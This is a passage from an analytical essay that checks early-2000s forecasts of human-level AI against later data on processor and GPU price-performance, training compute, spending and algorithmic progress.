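Vinge's range comes from Markoff's (2016) account in the New York Times. Bill Joy, the co-founder of Sun Microsystems, wrote *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* for Wired mainly to warn about the dangers of new technology. He took the case for intelligent machines largely from Kurzweil and Moravec, and expected computers to be a million times as powerful by 2030 as they were in 2000. Lanier associated Joy's fears with the year 2020, but he was paraphrasing Joy. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has said that around 2001, after reading Kurzweil, he settled on 2028.

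Bostrom and Joy therefore committed to dates only for the hardware, although Bostrom also gave odds for superintelligence. Vinge and Legg gave dates for the intelligence itself. Moravec and Kurzweil dated both, and the gap shows how long each thought the software would take. In both his 1999 and 2005 books, Kurzweil put human-level AI in 2029, six to nine years after his dates for the hardware. Moravec allowed between ten and twenty years.

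Foresight Institute's *Early retirement*, a later blog post, compares the two men's dates and considers whether hardware or a missing idea would delay AI. If hardware was the limit, AI might improve gradually as machines did, as Moravec imagined. If the idea came only after hardware as powerful as the brain had become cheap, AI would arrive suddenly and could run on machines that were already plentiful. The post puts human-level thought at between 10 and 100 trillion operations per second, somewhat below Moravec's figure. That much computing cost between $25,000 and $250,000 at the graphics processor prices of the time. If the estimate was right, a well-funded laboratory could already afford the hardware and lacked only the software.

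## What a dollar of computing bought after 2005

The hardware forecasts of around 2000 all assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would keep doubling every one to two years. Ordinary processors fell behind that pace within a few years. Graphics processors came much closer to it, although some of their gains come from using less precise arithmetic.

### Why clock speeds stalled

For decades, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Flamm (2018), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, describes the rule behind this, called Dennard scaling. If a transistor's length shrinks by 30 percent, its area and power use both halve, and it can switch about 40 percent more often. A chip of the same size can then hold twice as many transistors and run faster without using more power or getting hotter.

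Around 2004, the power each transistor used stopped falling in step with its size. If each new transistor uses only 30 percent less power instead of 50 percent less, a chip with twice as many produces 40 percent more heat from the same area, and nearly four times as much after four such generations. Higher clock speeds made this worse because they needed disproportionately more power. Intel's fastest chips stayed at about 4 GHz for years. IBM got a mainframe processor to 5.5 GHz in 2012 with advanced cooling, but its next mainframe processors ran more slowly.

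Transistors were still getting cheaper, so manufacturers used them to put several processors, called cores, on each chip. Extra cores help only with work that a program can divide among them. If a fraction p of the work can be divided among n cores, the program runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If 90 percent of a program's work can be divided among cores, 16 cores make it 6.4 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. Heat also limited how many cores could run at once. Researchers projected that by 2018, as many as half of a chip's cores might have to stay off at any given time.

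Flamm measured the slowdown with SPEC's single-task benchmarks. On programs that mostly use whole numbers, the speed of Intel's desktop processors rose by 58 percent a year from 1995 to 2000, by about a third a year from 2000 to 2004, and by 17 percent a year from 2005 to 2016. The doubling time therefore went from 18 months to 29 and then to 53. The popular version of Moore's law was about right for processor speed in the late 1990s, when Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom were writing.

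### Processor prices after 2000

Flamm also collected two decades of Intel's list prices and used them to build a hedonic price index, which corrects for features such as speed, on-chip memory and power use.

| Period | Yearly fall in quality-adjusted price | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| September 1998 – October 2001 | 73% | 6 months |
| October 2001 – February 2004 | 50% | 12 months |
| February 2004 – January 2006 | 14% | 4.7 years |
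| January 2006 – January 2009 | 37% | 1.5 years |
| January 2009 – November 2010 | 14% | 4.7 years |
| November 2010 – July 2014 | 3% | 24 years |

The last figure measures Intel's prices, not its technical progress. Flamm thought that manufacturing progress had slowed, that Intel was passing less of its cost savings on to buyers, or both.

Intel's own cost figures are inconclusive. In 2012 it told investors that the cost of making a transistor had fallen by 28 to 30 percent a year between 2004 and 2007. In 2015 it gave 16 to 18 percent for the same years, probably because it had changed how it measured a transistor's area. Companies that paid other firms to make their chips were clearer. Several complained that transistors had stopped getting cheaper around 2012, and the graphics chip designers NVIDIA and AMD skipped a generation of manufacturing technology, waiting five years for the next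 one.

AI Impacts had noticed a slowdown by 2015. It estimated that computing power per dollar had risen tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter of a century, but that the recent rate was a tenfold rise every 10 to 16 years. In 2017 it found the same range for the cheapest hardware between 2011 and 2017. The doubling time had lengthened from about 14 months to between 3 and 4.8 years.

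Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, continued Nordhaus's approach up to 2022, dividing the SPEC scores of processors by their prices in constant dollars. Their yearly rates look like ordinary percentages but are base-10 logarithms. For example, the cost of computing fell by "9.0 percent" a year from 2005 to 2015, so a dollar bought twice as much after 3.4 years. At an ordinary fall of 9 percent a year, that would take more than seven years.

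Averaged across four benchmarks, the doubling time was 1.5 years from 2000 to 2005, 3.4 years from 2005 to 2015, and 21 years from 2015 to 2022. The last average combines very different results. For running many whole-number tasks at once, which makes good use of extra cores, the doubling time after 2015 was about six years. For single tasks with a lot of decimal arithmetic, computing got 15 percent more expensive every year. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and shortages during the pandemic may have contributed. SPEC results come mostly from servers, so home computers may have followed a different path.

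People can also rent computing power over the internet. Coyle and Hampton tracked the British prices of two popular classes of computer that Amazon rents out, adjusted for inflation and performance. These prices fell fastest around late 2013, when competitors entered the market, and more slowly from the mid-2010s. Competition seems to have mattered at least as much as engineering in lowering prices.

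### Graphics processors and less exact arithmetic

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip designed to draw images. It does the same simple calculation for huge numbers of pixels, so its designers used many small cores instead of a few fast ones. NVIDIA's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 14,000 to 17,000 cores, depending on the version. Designers can make such a chip faster by fitting more cores on it, even if each core runs at a modest clock speed.

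Dividing work among many processors doesn't speed up every program, as Moravec had found with the Connection Machine. Neural networks suit parallel hardware much better than his robot's map did, because most of their work is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices, which thousands of cores can do together. AI researchers therefore benefited from GPUs while many other programs were barely speeding up.

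*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes how the chips then became more specialized. In 2017 NVIDIA added Tensor Cores, circuits that only multiply and add matrices. One of the first Tensor Cores could multiply two four-by-four matrices and add a third in one clock cycle. That takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions, whereas an ordinary core does one of each per cycle.

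The other change was a move to numbers with fewer bits. Scientists usually store a number in 64 bits, and graphics programs in 32. A 16-bit number keeps only about three decimal digits, and a 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Numbers with fewer bits need simpler circuits and less memory, so halving the bits usually doubles the speed. Neural networks often work well with rough numbers, because no single number matters much to the result.

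NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that the company's chips had become 1,000 times as fast for AI in eight years. But the 2016 figure is for 16-bit numbers and the final one is for 4-bit numbers, which accounts for a factor of about four. Another factor of two comes from sparsity, a shortcut that works only if at least two of every four numbers are zero. Without these two factors, the gain is about 130 times. That is still seven doublings in eight years, but designers can't repeat the step from 16 bits to 4.

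Some new chips are even slower than their predecessors at 64-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA's 64-bit performance peaked in 2022, and its 2025 B300 chip has so few 64-bit circuits that AMD's competing chip is 63 times as fast at this precision. The B300 is therefore a poor buy for a climate scientist who needs 64-bit numbers.

### How quickly GPUs got cheaper

Del Sozzo and colleagues collected data on 102 data-center GPUs that NVIDIA released between 2007 and 2025, and found launch prices for 68 of them. The table gives the growth in computing per dollar across those 68 chips.

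| What the dollar buys | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations | 40.8% | 2.0 years |
| 16-bit operations, with sparsity | 49.7% | 1.7 years |
| 32-bit operations | 31.3% | 2.5 years |
| 32-bit operations, with sparsity | 39.6% | 2.1 years |
| 64-bit operations, on chips with few 64-bit cores | 4.9% | 14 years |
| Memory capacity | 9.0% | 8 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 7.8% | 9 years |

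Memory bandwidth is how much data can move between the chip and its memory each second. The top chip of 2007 could do about five operations in the time it took to fetch one byte, while the top chip of 2025 can do about 300 at 16-bit precision. A program that uses each byte only a few times leaves most of the new chip idle.

In Kurzweil's comparison of 1967 and 2003, computers got both faster and cheaper. By contrast, the fastest GPU of each year doubled in speed at 16 bits every 16 months, but its launch price rose by 22.7 percent a year, doubling every 41 months. Computing per dollar therefore doubled only about every 26 months. The cheapest of these chips cost $1,300 and the most expensive $55,000, so a buyer with a fixed budget of $1,000 could not afford any of them and had to buy a consumer graphics card.

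The 16-bit trend has the same weakness as Kurzweil's curve, because it changes units partway through. NVIDIA's chips had no special circuits for 16-bit numbers before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used their 32-bit speeds for those years. Some of the measured growth is therefore a one-time gain from switching to 16-bit speeds. On the other hand, they didn't correct prices for inflation, so growth in constant dollars was somewhat faster than the table suggests. They don't expect the trends to continue at the same rates, since lower precision and joining two chips into one are both short-term solutions.

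*Trends in GPU price-performance*, from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, estimated that performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 years for GPUs used in machine learning research and every 2.95 years for the top GPUs at any given time. Epoch AI's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) estimated a doubling time of 2.6 years.

The latest edition gives a faster rate of improvement. According to Epoch AI (2026), the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023, in constant 2025 dollars, which is a doubling time of 1.7 years. The series runs only from the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025, and the gains came in spurts as customers moved to new generations of chips. A three-year period with two generations could easily give a different rate from a period with one.

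A longer comparison gives the same rate, which suggests that it isn't just an accident of timing. Epoch AI calculates that NVIDIA's GB300 is about 200 times as fast as the P100 and costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation. It therefore offers 37 times the performance per dollar. Over nine years, that is an increase of 49 percent a year, although two chips can't show whether the rate was steady.

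### Why the studies disagree

| Source | Hardware | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Cheapest hardware, 32-bit | 2011–2017 | 3–4.8 years |
| Coyle and Hampton | Processors | 2005–2015 | 3.4 years |
| Coyle and Hampton | Processors | 2015–2022 | 21 years |
| Coyle and Hampton | GPUs, 32-bit | 2006–2015 | 2.1 years |
| Coyle and Hampton | GPUs, 32-bit | 2015–2022 | 3.7 years |
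| Rahman | AI hardware | Edition of 2024 | 2.6 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | NVIDIA datacenter GPUs, 32-bit | 2007–2025 | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | NVIDIA datacenter GPUs, 16-bit | 2007–2025 | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI | AI chips, by spending | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years |

The largest difference is between CPUs and GPUs, so the overall doubling time depends on how much people use each. Coyle and Hampton combined the two into a single index, but they had no data on usage, so they assumed that GPUs did 1 percent of the computing in 2006. If that share grew by 10 percent a year, the combined index had a doubling time of 16 years after 2015. If it grew by 30 percent a year, the doubling time was 3.6 years. An AI laboratory does nearly all of its heavy computing on GPUs and similar chips, so the slower version of the index has little bearing on its costs.

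Tensor Cores explain much of the remaining disagreement. Epoch's earlier studies counted them separately from ordinary cores, while Del Sozzo and colleagues switched to Tensor Core speeds as soon as NVIDIA introduced them. The two approaches give growth in performance per dollar of 30 and 41 percent a year at 16 bits, and 30 and 31 percent at 32 bits. Coyle and Hampton used Epoch's older data for their GPU figures, and the slowdown they found after 2015 comes just before Tensor Cores arrived. A study that measured only 32-bit speed on ordinary cores would miss the improvement that designers were working on hardest.

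The studies also weight the chips differently. A regression on 170 devices gives a rarely used chip as much influence as a bestseller, whereas Epoch's new series weights chips by spending. Weighting by spending better measures what buyers got, but it doesn't show the best deal available. Most of the money goes to NVIDIA, whose high profit margins make its chips worse value than some that other companies design for their own use.

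None of these studies has very good price data. NVIDIA usually doesn't announce prices for its best datacenter chips, and large customers negotiate their own. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Hardware* takes some of its launch prices from news coverage and price archives, according to its note on methods. Underestimating the prices of only the recent chips would make progress look too fast.

Most of the figures also leave out electricity and cooling, as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) warns about its version of Epoch's data. This omission probably doesn't exaggerate the trend, because the electricity used per calculation has been falling faster than the purchase price per calculation. The power use of the fastest GPUs rose from 171 to 1,100 watts between 2007 and 2025, but their 16-bit speed per watt doubled every 1.6 years, faster than their speed per dollar.

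The premise that price-performance doubles every one to two years is therefore false for ordinary processors after 2005, but roughly true for the calculations that neural networks use, with a doubling time close to two years.

### The memory shortage

AI chips need a lot of fast memory, and by the end of 2025 manufacturers couldn't make enough of it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that AI chip production in 2025 was limited by high-bandwidth memory and by packaging, the step that joins memory and processor, rather than by the supply of processor chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that demand from data centers has pushed up the price of memory chips and could slow the development of AI.

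Memory prices had already stopped falling at their old rate. According to Flamm, South Korean export prices for DRAM fell by 38 percent a year from 2005 to 2011, then rose by about 2 percent a year until 2016. With progress this slow, a shortage could interrupt the decline in the cost of computing.

How far it has done so in 2026 is unclear. Epoch's price-performance series ends in December 2025, just as the shortage was becoming serious, and a higher price for memory doesn't raise the price of a computer by the same percentage. If memory makes up a quarter of a graphics card's price and the price of memory doubles, the card costs 25 percent more, which undoes about eight months of progress at a doubling time of two years. Temporary shortages like this can make a forecast for a particular year badly wrong, but they matter much less over two decades.

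### Does $1,000 buy a brain's worth of computing?

Moravec expected $1,000 to buy 10^14 operations per second in the 2020s, or about 2030 at the latest. Kurzweil expected it to buy 10^16 around 2023. Whether they were right depends on which operations we count.

The 32-bit price-performance of consumer hardware has changed little since 2022. Steven Ponce's replot of Epoch's data shows the best available card rising from about 500 million operations per second per dollar in 2008 to over 50 billion in 2022, with AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX. That is a hundredfold gain in 14 years, or a doubling every 2.1 years. At the 2022 level, $1,000 buys a little over 5 × 10^13 operations per second.

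NVIDIA launched its GeForce RTX 5080 in January 2025 at $999, so the card is convenient for scoring both forecasts. NVIDIA's specifications list 56 trillion operations per second at 32 bits, about 225 trillion at 16 bits on the Tensor Cores, and 1,801 trillion at 4 bits with sparsity. The card needs a computer to run, so the table also shows what $1,000 buys if the rest of the machine costs another $1,000.

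| Precision | $1,000 of graphics card | $1,000 of whole computer | Moravec's 10^14 | Kurzweil's 10^16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 5.6 × 10^13 | 2.8 × 10^13 | Not yet | Missed by 180 to 360 times |
| 16-bit | 2.3 × 10^14 | 1.1 × 10^14 | Reached | Missed by 44 to 89 times |
| 4-bit, with sparsity | 1.8 × 10^15 | 9 × 10^14 | Reached | Missed by 6 to 11 times |

Inflation makes the test somewhat easier. Consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so Moravec's $1,000 is worth about $2,000 today. That pays for both the card and the rest of the computer, so we can use the column for the card alone.

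Moravec's forecast has done well. Even on the strictest reading, which uses 32-bit numbers, the price of a whole computer and no allowance for inflation, price-performance has to double fewer than two more times to reach his threshold. At 2.5 years per doubling, that would take until about the end of 2029. The 16-bit row is arguably fairer, because he derived his threshold from programs that detect edges in images, which don't need very exact numbers. On that reading, computers reached the threshold several years before he predicted.

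However, he was right about peak speed, whereas his figures for the 1990s came from benchmarks. The speeds in the table are theoretical maximums that a chip reaches only when it never has to wait for data. By Moravec's rule of one megabyte per MIPS, a brain-sized computer also needs 100,000 gigabytes of memory. The datacenter GPU with the most memory for its price offers about 12 gigabytes per $1,000, less than 1/8,000 of that amount. Disks are cheaper but much slower.

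Memory bandwidth is also a problem. At best, $1,000 of datacenter GPU can read about 330 billion bytes per second from its memory. A program that used each stored connection only once before moving on to the next, as a brain does, would do perhaps 3 × 10^11 operations per second, about 1/300 of Moravec's threshold. Programs can avoid much of this problem by handling many inputs together, so that they use each number they fetch more than once. This works better for a company serving thousands of customers at once than for a single robot.

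Kurzweil's forecast failed on every line of the table. Low precision is the fair test, since he said his figures for 2000 and later assumed neural-network calculations. The most generous measure is bit-operations, which Epoch AI uses and which counts an operation on 8-bit numbers as eight. The best chip in Epoch's data, Google's TPU v6e, offers 3.6 × 10^12 of these per second per dollar. That is 3.6 × 10^15 per second for $1,000, about a third of what Kurzweil expected for 2023, and the chip isn't a consumer product.

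### Kurzweil's curve and his new chart

The curve that Kurzweil fitted to twentieth-century data gives about 10^17 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2026. The RTX 5080 delivers roughly 1,800 times less at 32 bits and 56 times less at 4 bits. The curve reached the card's 32-bit speed in 2016, about nine years before the card arrived, and its 4-bit speed in late 2020, about four years before.

But the gap is growing. The curve's doubling time has been below one year since about 2015, while GPU price-performance has taken two years or more to double at a fixed precision. If it doubles every 2.5 years, $1,000 spent on graphics cards would buy 10^16 operations per second at 32 bits in about 2044, two decades after Kurzweil's date. The data since 2005 are therefore strong evidence against a doubling time that keeps shrinking. They fit a roughly constant rate much better, or a slower one after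 2005 if we hold the precision fixed.

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil presents the record as a success. His updated chart runs from 1939 to 2023 and shows the best price-performance achieved by each date in constant 2023 dollars. The last point is Google's TPU v5e, at about 130 billion calculations per second per dollar. He writes that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as when his previous book came out in 2005. That is a doubling every 16 months, faster than any of the GPU studies found.

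Part of the difference comes from his choice of machines. The series moves from general-purpose computers to a chip that does little besides low-precision arithmetic for neural networks, and Google rents out that chip instead of selling it. A chart of record-breakers can reasonably include the chip, since people use such chips for AI, but the series then covers a narrower kind of computing at the end than at the beginning, which makes the growth look faster.

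Even on this favourable chart, $1,000 bought only 1.3 × 10^14 calculations per second in 2023, about 75 times less than the 10^16 Kurzweil had forecast for that year. His new book uses a lower estimate for the brain, 10^14, the same as Moravec's. By that estimate, $1,000 did buy a brain's worth of computing in 2023, as he had predicted, but only because he had lowered the estimate by a factor of a hundred.

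## Whether cheaper hardware set the pace of AI

The argument from cheap hardware also assumed that computing power was the main constraint on AI, and that AI would have to wait until a brain's worth of computing cost about $1,000. The first assumption has held up fairly well since 2012. The second failed because companies became willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a single model.

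In 2012 a researcher could still change the field with cheap hardware. Alex Krizhevsky, a student at the University of Toronto, trained an image recognition network called AlexNet in under a week on two graphics cards that together cost about $1,000. AlexNet won a competition that year by a wide margin, and many researchers switched to neural networks as a result. Epoch AI estimates that training AlexNet took 4.7 × 10^17 operations (FLOP) and that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10^26, about a billion times as many.

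The table shows how long the $999 graphics card of 2025 would take to do the same training if it always ran at its full 16-bit speed.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on one $999 card |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 4.7 × 10^17 | 35 minutes |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 44 years |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 3,000 years |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 49,000 years |
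| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 70,000 years |

By Moravec's estimate, this card is already as fast as a brain. To train Grok 4 in a year, it would have to be 70,000 times faster, which is 16 doublings, or 32 years at two years per doubling. If AI developers had been limited to $1,000 machines, they could not have trained such a model until about 2057, unless better algorithms reduced the computation needed.

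### Price-performance and everything else

Developers can use more training compute because computing gets cheaper, because they spend more on it, or because they keep their chips busier. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models, the largest of their time, has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. Chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Dividing one by the other gives

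5 / 1.49 = 3.4

so everything except price-performance multiplied training compute by about 3.4 a year. If hardware improved only 1.4-fold a year, as longer studies of GPUs suggest, the remainder is 3.6. Epoch AI's separate estimate that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year falls between the two.

Both inputs are uncertain. Epoch AI's 90 percent range is 4 to 6 for the growth of training compute and 1.36 to 1.66 for price-performance. Combining the extremes puts the remainder between 2.4 and 4.4, and even the low end is well above the gain from cheaper hardware.

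We can check the result against *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), in which Konstantin Pilz and colleagues studied 500 of the computer clusters that companies and governments use to run AI. The performance of the leading clusters doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025, or 1.33 times a year, while their hardware cost doubled once a year. Price-performance therefore improved by a third of a doubling a year.

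Comparing two individual models leads to a somewhat different answer. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites an estimate that GPT-3 would have cost at least $4.6 million to train on rented computers in 2020. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train. The cost rose about 107-fold and the training compute 1,600-fold, so each dollar bought about 15 times as much compute.

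| Data | Total growth per year | From computing per dollar | From everything else | Share of doublings due to computing per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training runs, recent chip trend | 5.0 | 1.49 | 3.4 | 25% |
| Frontier training runs, longer chip trend | 5.0 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 21% |
| Leading AI supercomputers | 2.5 | 1.26 | 2.0 | 25% |
| GPT-3 to Grok 4 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 37% |

The last row probably overstates the effect of cheaper hardware, because developers also lowered the cost of a run by learning to use their chips more efficiently. Cheaper hardware therefore accounted for between a fifth and a third of the growth in training compute, measured in doublings, and higher spending accounted for most of the rest.

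Epoch AI has also split the growth since 2018 by its physical causes. Chip speed grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the length of training runs 1.53-fold. The 1.41 figure measures speed alone, not price-performance, which would also account for the higher price of faster chips. More chips and longer runs also add to the cost. Only better use of the chips is free, and Epoch AI found that it improved by about 10 percent a year, based on just 22 models.

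Training runs can't keep getting longer at this rate. A developer who starts a very long run commits to today's chips and methods, and a rival who starts later with better ones may finish first. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach nine months by around 2027, and runs longer than that probably make no economic sense. If runs stopped getting longer and other trends continued, training compute would grow 3.3-fold a year instead of 5-fold.

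### Who paid, and how much

The estimate of $490 million for Grok 4 comes from multiplying the 246 million hours on H100 chips that Epoch AI calculates the training took by a rental price of about $2 an hour. The training also used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which would cost $25 million to $62 million at the prices Epoch AI assumes, so most of the cost was for hardware. These figures cover only the training, not the researchers' salaries or their earlier experiments. They rely on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI describes as often vague.

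Estimates for other models can be even rougher. When a company discloses too little, Epoch AI infers the training compute from the model's test scores, a method that was off by an average factor of 2.2 when checked against known cases. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP in one list and 2.1 × 10^26 in another. Because training compute grows 5-fold a year, a threefold error of this kind equals about eight months of growth and hardly affects the long-term trend.

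Companies spend far more on computing in total than on any single training run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This spending includes the cost of serving customers. The largest known data center, Musk's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. That is over six million times the capacity of the $999 card, far more than the factor of 1,000 that Moravec allowed for training.

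Villa disagreed with Moravec and was right that an expensive first machine would be worth building, because millions of customers now share the cost of training it. But investors became willing to pay for one only after the programs had begun to work on cheap hardware.

Spending can't continue to grow this quickly for long. If the cost of the largest run rose 3.5-fold a year from $490 million in 2025, it would reach $1 trillion in 2031, which is roughly the annual total that Epoch AI reports all capital spending on AI is already approaching. Developers may struggle to raise the money even before then. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) notes that the largest laboratories are planning infrastructure that costs far more than their current profits, though it argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Once spending levels off, growth in training compute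 will depend mainly on price-performance again, as the forecasters of 2000 assumed.

### Evidence that computing power matters most

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of more computing power had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. He attributed this to the exponentially falling cost of computing. In chess, deep search beat programs that relied on an understanding of the game, and much the same happened later in go. In speech recognition and computer vision, methods that learn from data replaced hand-built descriptions of sounds and shapes.

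These are mostly the same fields Moravec used, so Hanson could again object that much of AI seemed to need knowledge rather than speed. Language models have since weakened this objection. They answer questions about law, medicine and everyday life using what they learned from text, without anyone entering the facts by hand. Extra computing power also helped programs gain knowledge, because it let them learn from far more text.

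The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that people still contribute a great deal. Image recognition networks, for example, work well partly because their designers built in the assumption that an object stays the same wherever it appears in the picture. Brooks is right about the design, but it is much more general than the rules it replaced.

Controlled experiments are better evidence than history, in which computing power, algorithms and data all improved together. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained many models of different sizes using the same method. They measured each model's loss, which is lower the better the model predicts the next piece of text. With the best choice of model size, the loss fell steadily as compute C increased:

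L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much compute reduces the loss by about 11 percent. This relationship held over many orders of magnitude, so a developer could predict how much a larger run would improve the loss before paying for it. Moravec could only point out that programs improved at around the same time as their computers.

A lower loss doesn't translate directly into new abilities. Pilz and colleagues note that a model's measured performance can improve smoothly while an ability such as solving coding problems appears suddenly. The scaling results justify spending more on computing, but they can't be used to predict how much computing AGI would need.

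### The part played by algorithms and data

Algorithms have also improved quickly. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. That is a 2.8-fold gain a year, but their range of 5 to 14 months means the gain could be anywhere from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and other colleagues instead combined many tests into one scale and estimated somewhat faster progress.

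Comparing individual models suggests a similar rate. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 with 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a sixth of what OpenAI had used 21 months earlier for GPT-4. This works out to a 2.8-fold gain per year, which is if anything too low, because DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than the original GPT-4 on many standard tests.

If training compute grows 5-fold each year and better algorithms make it about 3 times as effective each year, the combined gain is about 15-fold a year. Cheaper hardware accounts for about 15 percent of the doublings in that total. By this measure, it contributed much less to recent progress than either spending or algorithms.

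But algorithmic progress may itself depend on computing power. Ho's 2024 study implied that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues removed the main innovations from small models one at a time and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the missing gain came from replacing an older type of network with the transformer, the design that nearly all language models now use. The transformer's advantage is modest for small models and very large for frontier models, so it would have helped much less on the hardware of 1998.

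Researchers also need computing power to find better algorithms. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big AI companies use a lot of it for experiments that compare training methods. This resembles Moravec's view that progress in AI depends on how many trials researchers can run and how fast their machines are.

Grok 4 shows that scale alone has limits. According to Transformer, xAI used more data in the initial stage of training than any other model had, yet reviewers didn't find Grok 4 much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements its competitors had, but this is unconfirmed because none of these companies publishes its methods in full.

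Data matters too, and a developer with too little of it will waste computing power. In 2022 DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher (5.8 × 10^23 FLOP compared with 6.3 × 10^23). Chinchilla was a quarter of the size but was trained on more than four times as much text, and it did better on nearly every test. Gopher had been too large for the amount of text it was trained on.

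In some fields, developers can use computing power to generate training data. Epoch AI leaves two versions of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo out of its trend for frontier models because most of their training compute went into simulating games to learn from. This works when a computer can check the result, as in games, mathematics and much of programming. It is much harder for skills that need an expert's judgment or a long real-world experiment.

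The premise that AI was short of computing power was therefore largely right, even for many fields that seemed to lack knowledge instead. The weakness in the early case for AGI was the assumption that software would automatically follow hardware. Developers also needed better algorithms and enormous amounts of text, and the internet happened to supply the text.

### The price of a fixed capability

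Many people now track how much it costs to get a particular result from AI, instead of how much computing a dollar buys. The two are related, but hardware is only part of the first. Pilz and colleagues describe an investment i that buys a training budget of f_h(i) operations, where f_h depends on hardware prices. An algorithm then turns the budget into performance p:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

The same performance costs less if either hardware or algorithms improve. Training a program to classify images from ImageNet, a standard collection, with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a 200-fold fall. Over those four years, hardware that doubles in price-performance every two years accounts for a factor of 4, and algorithms that halve the required compute every nine months account for a factor of 40. Multiplied together, these give a 160-fold fall, close to the one observed.

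For language models, people usually measure the price of using a model rather than training it. Companies charge by the token, a piece of text that is typically a short word or part of a longer one. According to Epoch AI, the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. The upper end shouldn't be taken as a lasting rate, because prices can fall very steeply when a small model soon matches a level that only a large, expensive model could reach at first.

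The price per token can also fall faster than the price of completing a task. Suppose one model answers a question in 1,000 tokens at $10 per million, and a later model needs 5,000 tokens at $1 per million. The price per token has fallen tenfold, but the price of the answer has only halved, from 1 cent to half a cent. Many recent models write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

Gundlach and other colleagues avoided this problem in *The Price of Progress* (2025) by measuring the cost of running a whole test. They found that the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked at models that anyone can download and run, where competition leaves less room for large profit margins, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall was about 3-fold a year,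 close to Ho's estimate for training.

| What gets cheaper | Improvement per year | Halving time of the price |
|---|---|---|
| Computing on AI chips, 2023–2025 | 1.49-fold | 20 months |
| Training an ImageNet classifier to 93%, 2017–2021 | 3.8-fold | 6 months |
| A fixed score on AI tests (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5- to 10-fold | 4–5 months |
| Language model use at fixed performance (Epoch AI) | 9- to 900-fold | 1–4 months |

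Operations per second are also an increasingly poor guide to how much useful work chips can do, because chips spend so much time waiting for data from memory. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a new index that accounts for memory and the links between chips. By this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

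Projecting the price of a fixed level of performance shows when an existing ability will become cheap, but not when a new one will appear. Pilz and colleagues distinguish between an access effect and a performance effect. When training gets more efficient, small developers can match last year's best models, and large developers can build better ones. The $1,000 machine therefore gets each ability after the large data center does. The delay can be short, as Epoch AI found that frontier performance becomes available on consumer hardware within a year. Moravec's cheap machine was therefore a reasonable basis for estimating when AI would be widely used, but a poor one for estimating when it would be invented.

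### Forecasts since 2020

The most detailed successor to the forecasts of 2000 is the draft report *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020), which Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy. She forecast when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

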